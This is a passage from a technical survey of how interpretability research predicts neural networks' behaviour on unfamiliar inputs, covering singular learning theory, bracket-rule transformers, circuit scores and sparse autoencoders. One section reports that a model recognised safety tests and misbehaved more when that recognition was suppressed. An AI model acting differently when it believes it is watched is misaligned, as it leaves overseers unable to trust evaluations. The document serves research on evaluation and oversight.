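where n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss on them. The lower its free energy, the more probability the region receives. The second term has a simple origin. With n examples, the data can't distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of such settings around the solution is about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n.

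Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while a complex one has zero loss and λ = 100. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 192 and 921, so the learner strongly favours the simple one. With a million examples, they are about 10,138 and 1,382, so the learner favours the complex one. The preference switches at around 104,000 examples. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the learner favours the one with the lower λ at every sample size.

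Watanabe proved that the same number, λ, also determines generalisation: when the model can represent the truth exactly, the learner's expected error on new data from the same source is about λ/n. This resembles the argument that simple rules overfit less, but it doesn't measure simplicity by counting parameters. It could therefore explain why networks with billions of weights generalise. It also suggests why internal structure matters, since how a network computes its answers determines which changes to its weights cancel out.

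Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, applied the theory to modular addition in a two-layer network. Their formulas give memorising solutions a higher λ than general ones, and their estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation. They do not claim that the theory predicts when the network will switch. The theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking that number stays fixed as training continues.

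Real networks learn by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in ordinary training. It is also unclear whether a low λ leads to a mechanism people can read. For one simple network that does modular addition, Levine lists as an open problem whether every exact solution with the lowest λ uses the circular waves. He suggests starting with modulus 5 and nine hidden neurons, so even a very small case was unsettled in September 2026.

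### Measurements in language models

Most attempts to apply singular learning theory to language models come from Timaeus, a non-profit that Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet founded. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that training data determine a model's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in use. On this view, underspecification arises because models with different structures can have the same training loss. He accepts that treating gradient descent as Bayesian learning is an approximation, and proposes to test the resulting predictions on real networks.

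Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, but *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the usual way to estimate it. A program repeatedly makes random changes to the trained weights while pulling them back towards their original values, and records the average rise in loss, which is small when λ is low.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) recounts how researchers used such estimates to divide a small language model's training into five stages. The model first learned common pairs of words or word fragments, then longer patterns. After that it developed the parts of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. The researchers could not identify the main change in the fifth stage.

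Later work groups pieces of text by how the estimates for different parts of a model change when the training data changes slightly. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable clusters in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. According to Levine, Timaeus has since found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model a hundred times larger. *Patterning* (2026) tries the reverse, choosing training data to produce a particular internal structure.

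In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an outside test of the theory, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They asked whether the theory and ablation identify the same parts of a network as important. They studied how Pythia-1B chooses the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, and first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components without using the theory. Removing the circuit's internal record of which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions had little effect.

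They then ranked all 144 components by their estimated λ and by the effect of ablating them. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, for which they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also question the estimates themselves. With standard settings, the random disturbances moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the region around the trained network. When they kept the disturbances small enough to preserve the predictions, the ordinary curvature of the loss explained almost the entire estimate, and the correction for anything more complicated came to about 0.03%. It is therefore unclear how much the theory's more elaborate geometry adds in practice. They tested one model on one artificial task, so their findings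 don't refute Timaeus's results, but they do show that a plausible cluster or a visible stage is weaker evidence than a circuit that holds up when tested by intervention.

Ji and colleagues report that other researchers have applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

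### Does anything like grokking happen in large language models?

The grokking that Nanda and colleagues observed requires many passes over a small training set, so that the network can memorise it first. Large language models are trained on most of their text about once, and they learn many things at the same time. Varma and colleagues expect these things to differ widely in speed and efficiency, which would blur any single jump in performance on unseen data.

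In *Embryology of AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Murfet said that for large models "nobody really expects to see hundreds of very clear step changes". Hoogland added that grokking, in which a network finds a simpler way to do equally well, is only one of two kinds of transition. In the other, the network does better by becoming more complex, as when a language model learns another pattern of grammar.

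A smooth average loss curve can still hide sudden changes in learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) breaks a language model's loss curve into many short bursts of learning, each involving particular tokens (words or word fragments). The bursts have similar shapes, and their sum is smooth because they happen at different times. The paper does not show that each burst replaces memorised text with a general rule.

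Experiments that interfere with training give better evidence for that link. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues, who noticed that language models developed an internal representation of sentence structure quite suddenly, shortly before their grammar improved. By changing when the representation developed, Chen and colleagues confirmed that it helped improve the models' grammar.

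Biderman and colleagues use examples like this to argue that interpretability research must study training as well as finished models. Otherwise researchers may mistake something left over from training for something the finished model relies on, as happened with class-selective neurons, which turned out to matter mainly early in training. They also point out that sparse autoencoders produce plausible-looking features even for networks with random, untrained weights, which can't have learned them. Their larger aim is to predict what a training run will produce, then to correct it midway, and eventually to design it in advance.

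Some safety researchers reply that deployed models need fixes now, whatever the theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but argue that they leave the causes in place. The modular addition work supports a moderate version of their view. Tracking the network through training showed that the rule had formed long before the test score improved. But Nanda and colleagues could track the rule only because they had already found it in the finished network.

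### Unseen pairs are not unfamiliar inputs

In modular addition, one rule is correct for every possible input, and the researchers know it. The training pairs are chosen at random from the full addition table and the test pairs are the rest, so the test pairs are in-distribution. When 30% of the table is used for training, each number appears about 34 times in first place and 34 times in second. Both numbers in nearly every test pair therefore appear many times in the training data, but not as that pair. The network can't receive an input from outside the table, because it has no symbol for 113.

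Most real tasks are less tidy. If the grass rule in the cow example has a lower λ than the animal rule, a Bayesian learner will favour the grass rule. The mistake would not show up in the λ/n formula, because the formula covers only new photos from the same source. Levine makes the general point that nothing in the theory ensures that training selects the intended solution rather than a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Researchers currently find out how a network extrapolates by watching it do so.

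## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals

A researcher who understands a network should be able to study it on ordinary inputs and predict what it will do with unfamiliar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 270 small transformers they had trained to judge strings of brackets.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

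Li and colleagues chose the training strings so that two rules fit all of them. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts the string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, so that o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it belongs to, so that o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

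Half of the training strings satisfy both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfy neither, like `()))`. The string `())(` satisfies only the counting rule:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The totals match at the end, so the counting rule accepts the string. By position 3, the string has two closing brackets but only one opening bracket, so the nesting rule rejects it. The out-of-distribution test consisted of a thousand strings of this kind. A model that rejects all of them scores 100%, and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

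The models had one, two or three layers and also differed in random seed and a few other training settings. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Of these models, 66 accepted every OOD string, as the counting rule does, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Many of the rest fell in between, particularly among the three-layer models.

Another 18 models behaved in a way that nobody would have expected from the two rules. They accepted the OOD strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, about 55%. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would wrongly accept half of the strings that should be rejected, and so a quarter of all strings.

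Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the finished network overrides it on familiar strings but not on others. All 18 were one-layer models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits. Many other one-layer models seemed to have the same shortcut at some stage of training. If they are right, a network can contain a rule that has no visible effect in any ordinary test but still determines its answers on unfamiliar inputs.

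### What the attention patterns predicted

Li and colleagues looked at a model's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. An attention head is a part of a transformer that weights each earlier position in the input by how much information it takes from there. The researchers recorded these weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

A position in a bracket string is a violation if more closing than opening brackets have appeared by that point. In `())(`, only position 3 is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 on `())(` would qualify, since only the violation gets more than 0.5. A head that gives violations the lowest weights also qualifies. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at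 least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Familiar strings such as `()))` contain both, so the researchers could identify these heads without using any OOD strings.

The prediction was that models with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the OOD strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so the prediction missed the other 32%. Two-layer models tended to follow the nesting rule anyway, which makes a high success rate easier to achieve.

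A tougher test is whether the heads predict a model's behaviour better than its training settings do. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on models not used to fit them. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | Settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
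|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When there were other models with the same depth and weight decay for comparison, these settings were more useful than a model's internals for predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. When the combination of settings was new, only the internals were useful.

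The statistics in the middle row include, for example, the largest weight and the share of weight near the end of the string. A standard learning algorithm combined them without any notion of nesting, and the resulting predictions were slightly better than those based on the pattern that people could explain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model's internals contain useful information than that human insight is needed to extract it.

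Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should become "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in every training sentence, but not in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary wrongly gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

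The predictive pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than 0.2 of its weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the models with such a head, 76% preferred the main-clause rule on OOD sentences. This is modestly higher than the rate among all 79 models, which the published figures imply was about two-thirds. It is also unclear whether these heads detect the main auxiliary or the first one, because the two are always the same in the familiar sentences used to find the heads.

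### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

A natural explanation for the bracket result is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding positions.

The hierarchical heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do this only if the last position in the string is itself a violation, and otherwise give more weight to non-violations. Every OOD string ends with equal totals, so its last position is never a violation.

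Models whose heads acted as violation detectors on the OOD strings became worse at nesting after the ablation, as expected if those heads were helping. Models whose heads acted as sign-matchers on those strings became better at nesting. Their heads had been suppressing the nesting rule, even though they indicated its presence in the model. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be by-products of learning to nest, or may malfunction on OOD strings.

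This result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on OOD ones, which may partly explain the difference. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression effect as proof that suppression can happen, not as a general result.

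The ablations also showed that testing a component on familiar data can reveal little about what it does. Flattening all the attention weights reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on OOD accuracy. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Someone who tested only familiar strings would probably have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues think backup circuits may compensate for the loss on familiar strings but fail on others.

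### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual mistakes in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They studied mainly one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks and made two changes to the prompts for each:

| Task | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|
| Pick out the name that a sentence does not repeat | Chinese names; a reworded question |
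| Say whether a price lies between two limits | Another currency; typos |
| Name the country a city is in | Another language; unusual examples |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | New labels for the options; a misleading extra option |
| Refuse to say that a passage is from *Harry Potter* | Longer passages; a reworded question |

"Out-of-distribution" here means that the prompt changes in ways that should not affect how to solve the task. Huang and colleagues chose this definition because outsiders usually can't inspect a language model's training data. The changes still affected the model, and rewording the question about names, for example, cut its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

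Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether an answer came about in the usual way. For the task about cities, it works as follows:

1. Researchers propose an account of how the model solves the task. Here, it looks up the city's country, stores it and then writes it down.
2. They search for the place where the network stores the country. They have found it if copying the activity there from one prompt to another changes the second answer to the first prompt's country.
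3. They run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, note its answer and copy the activity from the storage place.
4. They paste this activity into runs on familiar prompts about other cities, all of which the model had answered correctly.
5. They count how often these runs now give the answer that the model gave to the unfamiliar prompt. The higher the share, the more likely that answer is to be right.

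Suppose an unfamiliar prompt gives two examples of cities in Suriname and then asks which country Lima is in. If the model answers "Peru", and pasting its activity into the other runs makes them answer "Peru" too, it probably used its usual mechanism. If it answers "Suriname" but the pasted activity still makes the other runs answer "Peru", it probably just repeated the examples.

This method can be used without knowing the right answer or collecting examples of mistakes, but it would miss an error that the model produces in the usual way. For example, if the model had stored Chile as Lima's country, all the runs would agree on "Chile".

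Huang and colleagues again measured success by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten OOD settings and improved the average by 13.84% over earlier baselines. When the currency was changed, its AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's confidence, measured as the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

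The model's confidence is much easier to obtain and was sometimes as good a predictor as counterfactual simulation, or better. On longer *Harry Potter* passages, confidence scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the scores were 0.810 and 0.785. Those questions range from abstract algebra to international law, but the researchers' account covered little more than how the model picks an option from a list.

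In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the shift. Each prompt about a city began with two examples from a single country, and examples from some countries misled the model much more than those from others.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
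| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With the Vietnamese examples, there was no reason to look inside the model. Confidence became a worse guide as the model made more mistakes, while counterfactual simulation stayed about as good as before. This is probably the best evidence so far that knowing a mechanism helps predict behaviour under distribution shift. But the task is very simple, and other researchers had already worked out how language models solve it.

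### Must an explanation be causal to predict?

Li and colleagues argue that a feature of a model's internals can help predict its behaviour without causing that behaviour. They compare their approach with genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. That link can help predict tolerance even if red hair doesn't cause it. They take an instrumentalist view, on which a scientific concept is justified if it makes good predictions, whether or not it describes a real mechanism.

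Huang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They trained probes to predict mistakes from the network's activity at the last word of the prompt, without testing whether the model used the information there. On familiar prompts about prices, the probes had an AUROC of 0.955, but this fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. On the task about names, it fell from 0.822 to 0.444 after rewording, which is worse than guessing. Many places in the network contained signals that predicted mistakes on familiar prompts, but few of these signals still worked after the prompts changed, and those that did tended to be where the network's activity affected its answer.

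These findings are compatible because the two teams predicted different things from different evidence. Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same data, and learned that the attention pattern was informative by testing all of them on the OOD strings. A company with one large model has no such set of models to compare. Huang and colleagues examined a single model, but had to run it on each unfamiliar input to predict whether its answer was likely to be wrong. Their method can therefore warn a user about a doubtful answer, but it doesn't identify the model's weak points in advance.

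A predictor of mistakes is a rule learned from data, so underspecification affects it too. A probe can rely on a feature that only correlates with mistakes on familiar prompts, just as a cow classifier can rely on grass. Evidence that the model uses the feature is some reason to expect it to keep predicting mistakes, though its role may change, as the correlation of 0.24 in the bracket models suggests. An explanation can therefore predict behaviour without being causal, but for a single model on a new kind of input, causal evidence is a better reason to trust the explanation.

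Researchers occasionally use a mechanism they have found in a model to predict a new failure. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues on how a language model performs a counting task. Gurnee's team used the model's attention patterns to work out a specific way to mislead it, a kind of visual illusion for the model, and used this to confirm their explanation.

### Comparing circuits in image models

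In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to turn the circuits of vision transformers into a general score of how well a model will classify images after a distribution shift. The score is meant to help people choose a model before deployment, when they have only unlabelled images from the new setting, and notice afterwards if its accuracy has dropped.

Dependency Depth Bias is a score for choosing between models. Monitoring a model involves extracting its circuit once on familiar images and once on new ones, then measuring the distance between the two circuits. One of several distances tested depends on how many connections the circuits share. If each circuit has 100 connections and 80 appear in both, there are 120 different connections in total, so the distance is 1 − 80/120, or about 0.33. Measured by correlation with actual performance, the score for choosing models improved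 on existing label-free indicators by an average of 13.4%, and the score for monitoring by an average of 34.1%.

The shifts were substantial. On *Terra Incognita*, a dataset of wildlife camera photos, models pretrained on the larger of two versions of ImageNet averaged 81% accuracy at the camera locations they were trained on and 34% at others. But the supplement to *Inside-Out* shows that ordinary in-distribution accuracy is sometimes a better guide to the best model than a circuit score. For models trained on cartoons and tested on sketches, in-distribution accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.921 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.887 to 0.914 for the three versions of the circuit score. For models trained on photos and tested on sketches, the circuit scores did better, at 0.913 to 0.929 compared with 0.885.

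Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) go further and offer a proof in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* They extract a separate circuit for each class in each domain, such as dogs in photos or horses in sketches. Their score for a model is

average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

where each comparison is between two domains. A high score means that the network recognises dogs in much the same way in photos and sketches, and does not use that mechanism for horses. Among 48 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy. The best of three older measures, which compare the models' activity without regard to how it arises, reached 0.58.

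According to the theorem, the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order is at most σ²/(M·m²), where M is the number of domains sampled, m is the true difference between the models' average scores, and σ² is the variance of that difference across domains. With m = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, this bound is 40% for ten domains and 4% for a hundred, but the benchmark on which the correlation was 0.88 has only four domains.

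This part of the proof covers only the ranking by circuit score. To extend it to a ranking by accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher average OOD accuracy always has a higher average score. They support this with experiments but do not prove it, and a correlation of 0.88 falls short of the perfect agreement the assumption requires. The sampled domains must also be independent draws from the same distribution as those the model will encounter in use, which is the usual assumption about examples applied to domains.

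Another possible sign of generalisation is how consistently a model uses its circuits. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, study new combinations of familiar parts, such as the command "jump twice" for a model that has seen "jump" and "walk twice". They measure whether changing one part of a command has a consistent effect inside the network. Across four transformer designs and two benchmarks, this measure correlated with OOD accuracy at 0.94. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) similarly proposes assessing a model by whether it applies the same circuit consistently.

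Developers can calculate all of these scores without knowing what a circuit computes. The scores are useful evidence that the internals matter, but a low score shows only that the model may fail, not how it would fail.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that evaluating a model should include studying its mechanisms. Two models can have the same benchmark score even if one relies on a fragile shortcut. They say interpretability can show which one does only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

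They illustrate the difficulty with a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine translation. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it isn't. Both descriptions fit every training sentence, and ablation on those sentences can't distinguish them. They imply different translations when the doctor is a woman, so only an unfamiliar input can show which is correct. The heads in the question-forming models pose the same problem, because they might detect either the main auxiliary or the first one.

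Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards and find that none clearly meets all of them. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, fail on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on their training data. Attention patterns fail on all three standards, though the failing rating for prediction seems too harsh given what these patterns revealed about the bracket models.

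*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition announced in 2026 that tests whether interpretability can make such predictions for much more capable models. The competition is named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for models that solve olympiad problems. Participants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, such as new names or added typos, and must predict whether the model will still succeed. The correct label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of the altered versions.

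For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the answer from the problem's numbers, so the organisers can generate as many new versions as they like. In their published examples, rephrasing one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typos to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These examples show that such changes can mislead strong models, but they don't show how often this happens.

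The organisers tested two simple baselines on an 8-billion-parameter model, on a task where guessing would be right half the time. A probe of the model's internal activity was right in 58% of cases, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right in 69%. The margins of error were large, at 7.5 and 10 points, and the probe had no obvious advantage. The rules allow participants to use output probabilities and other external statistics as well as internals, so even a very accurate winning method would not necessarily be a success for interpretability. The organisers scheduled the final results for December 1, 2026.

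### When a model recognises a test

Examining a model's internals can also show that a test is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use. For example, according to Anthropic's September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model often recognised contrived safety tests as tests, and sometimes said so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

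If a model can recognise that it is being tested, that recognition may change the behaviour being measured, unlike in real use. Adding more tests that the model can recognise would not solve this problem. Researchers could suppress the recognition to estimate what the model might do in a similar situation that it took to be real.

The estimate is rough because suppressing a representation may disturb other things in the network, which could cause some of the extra misbehaviour. Researchers can partly check for this by suppressing unrelated representations to the same degree and comparing the results. Even if the check finds no such side effects, the estimate applies only to the situations tested and does not predict the model's behaviour in general. It still gives developers a specific reason to distrust a good score, which they could not get from the score alone.

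## Why explanations can fail outside the data they were made on

Researchers explain a network by observing it and intervening on it while it processes a particular set of inputs. They fit the explanation to those inputs, much as training fits the network to its data, and the explanation can fail on other inputs for similar reasons. In the bracket models, for instance, some attention heads changed role on out-of-distribution strings.

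### Generalisation across inputs and across models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as a simpler stand-in that answers questions about the network. If the question is what answer a model f will give, the error of a stand-in g is how often the two disagree on inputs X from some distribution:

disagreement = P( g(X) ≠ f(X) )

The stand-in has to match what the model does, even when the model is wrong. A good explanation of the cow classifier would reproduce its mistake about empty meadows.

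An explanation generalises across inputs if its disagreement with the model stays low on inputs that researchers did not use to find it. As with a test score, checking it on new inputs from the same distribution bounds the disagreement on that distribution but not on others.

An explanation generalises across models if it holds for networks other than the one researchers studied, such as a larger version or a copy trained from a different random seed. An explanation can hold for all of one network's inputs without generalising across models. For example, the "Clock" algorithm accounts for one network's answers across the whole addition table, but some other networks use a different algorithm, called "Pizza".

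Inputs can also differ from the data an explanation was made on without being new to the model. A multilingual model has trained on plenty of French, but French is out-of-distribution for a tool fitted to the model's activity on English text. Many experiments on sparse autoencoders test only this milder kind of shift.

### Stand-ins that match only on familiar inputs

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks valid but doesn't reflect the network's computation. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) compares small transformers with simplified versions of them. The original transformers had to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Their accuracy was perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% on deeper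 nesting.

The second layer finds the bracket that needs closing by comparing lists of numbers that describe the positions in the string. Friedman and colleagues kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most across 1,000 training strings, a common way to make a network's activity simple enough to plot. With only four directions left, the simplified model still made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions often differed, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original.

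A simplified description of a network can be exact on familiar data and wrong elsewhere. Suppose a network represents two facts about each input, a and b, each either +1 or −1, as the pair of numbers (10a, 0.5b), and that its answer depends only on b. If a and b are equal for every familiar input, the network's activity is always (10, 0.5) or (−10, −0.5), and a researcher can summarise it by its position along the line through those two points without losing any information. For a new input with a = 1 and b = −1, the activity is (10, −0.5), but the summary replaces it with the nearest point on the line, about (9.95, 0.50). The summary therefore gives the answer for b = +1, although the network gives the answer for b = −1.

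Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that they did not fit to any data, in which the second layer attends only to the position it weights most. This version matched the original everywhere except on deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. An error in this direction is more worrying for safety because the simplified version makes the model look more reliable than it is.

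The problem also appeared in somewhat larger models that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these models on Java, and simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java code made no noticeable difference to the match. The gap between languages was widest where a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in the other languages.

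Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification to more varied data will help in some cases, but a network may represent an important feature so weakly that the simplification still drops it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that computes one easy and one hard feature. Keeping the two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

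### Features depend on the data and on chance

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activity x as a weighted sum of features, x̂. In the standard design, training minimises, apart from a scaling factor,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the features' strengths)

averaged over a large collection of text. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second keeps most features switched off. An SAE has a limited number of features, and giving one to a concept that rarely appears in the text reduces the total very little. What an SAE finds therefore depends on what researchers run through the network.

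An experiment on refusals shows how much the training data of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can matter. In a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, researchers located a "refusal direction", the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests. Removing it makes the model refuse less. They then trained two SAEs of the same size on this model, one with 400 million tokens of web text and the other with 400 million tokens of chat logs. The two scored similarly on a standard measure, accounting for 75% and 81%, respectively, of the variation in the model's activity on chats. But a single feature from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 features from the web-text SAE. A researcher with only the web-text SAE could easily have concluded that the model has no compact representation of refusal.

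The researchers trained only one SAE on each dataset, so chance may account for some of the difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the effect of chance in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same model and the same data, in the same order, and varied only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the features pointed in similar directions. Only 42% of features were shared for a small model, Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine SAEs for the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features had a clear meaning, so a clear meaning does not show that a feature is one of the network's basic parts. An older SAE design was more stable across seeds.

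More training data improves sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though the usual quality scores barely reflect the improvement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. Five million tokens were enough to reconstruct the activity of Gemma-2-2B nearly as well, but only 2% of the features matched, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

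Unstable features can still be meaningful. Two people can correctly describe the same positions on a map, one by how far north and east they are and the other by how far north-east and north-west. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that unstable SAE features often work this way, with different features spanning much the same space. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

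### Probes under distribution shift

SAE features could still be useful if they helped researchers build better probes. If simple rules overfit less, a probe that relies on a few meaningful features might work better on new kinds of input than one that uses all of a network's activity.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For eight tasks they also changed the test data, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The ordinary probes generally did better on the changed data.

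One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, which an automatic labelling tool described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, and the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The label was too broad, even though it fitted all the English evidence.

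They also found that a weak comparison can make SAEs look better than they are. SAE probes that used a whole text beat ordinary probes that used only its last token on 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task that matters more for safety, detecting whether a user intends harm. Their OOD test used new sources of prompts and new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). It also included harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on this test. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training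 the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team moved most of its effort away from SAEs.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports more mixed results on a different task, recognising whether a question can be answered. Ordinary probes outperformed SAE features within each domain, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to new domains.

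Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind work that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, and that a fairer test would let people use their understanding to choose which features to keep. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that one this large suggests the SAEs had missed the right concepts. Another participant pointed out that a model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, so an SAE could describe the model accurately and still do badly on the task. A better test of an explanation would be whether it predicts what the model itself will do.

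The objections seem right about what the experiments were testing, but the "living room" label was still wrong about when the feature would respond in French.

Probes can also keep working when the data changes, as the near-perfect ordinary probes for harmful intent did. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, probes for a model's mistakes became almost useless when the prompts changed. Neither result shows how a probe will do on a new task.

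### Features that carried over

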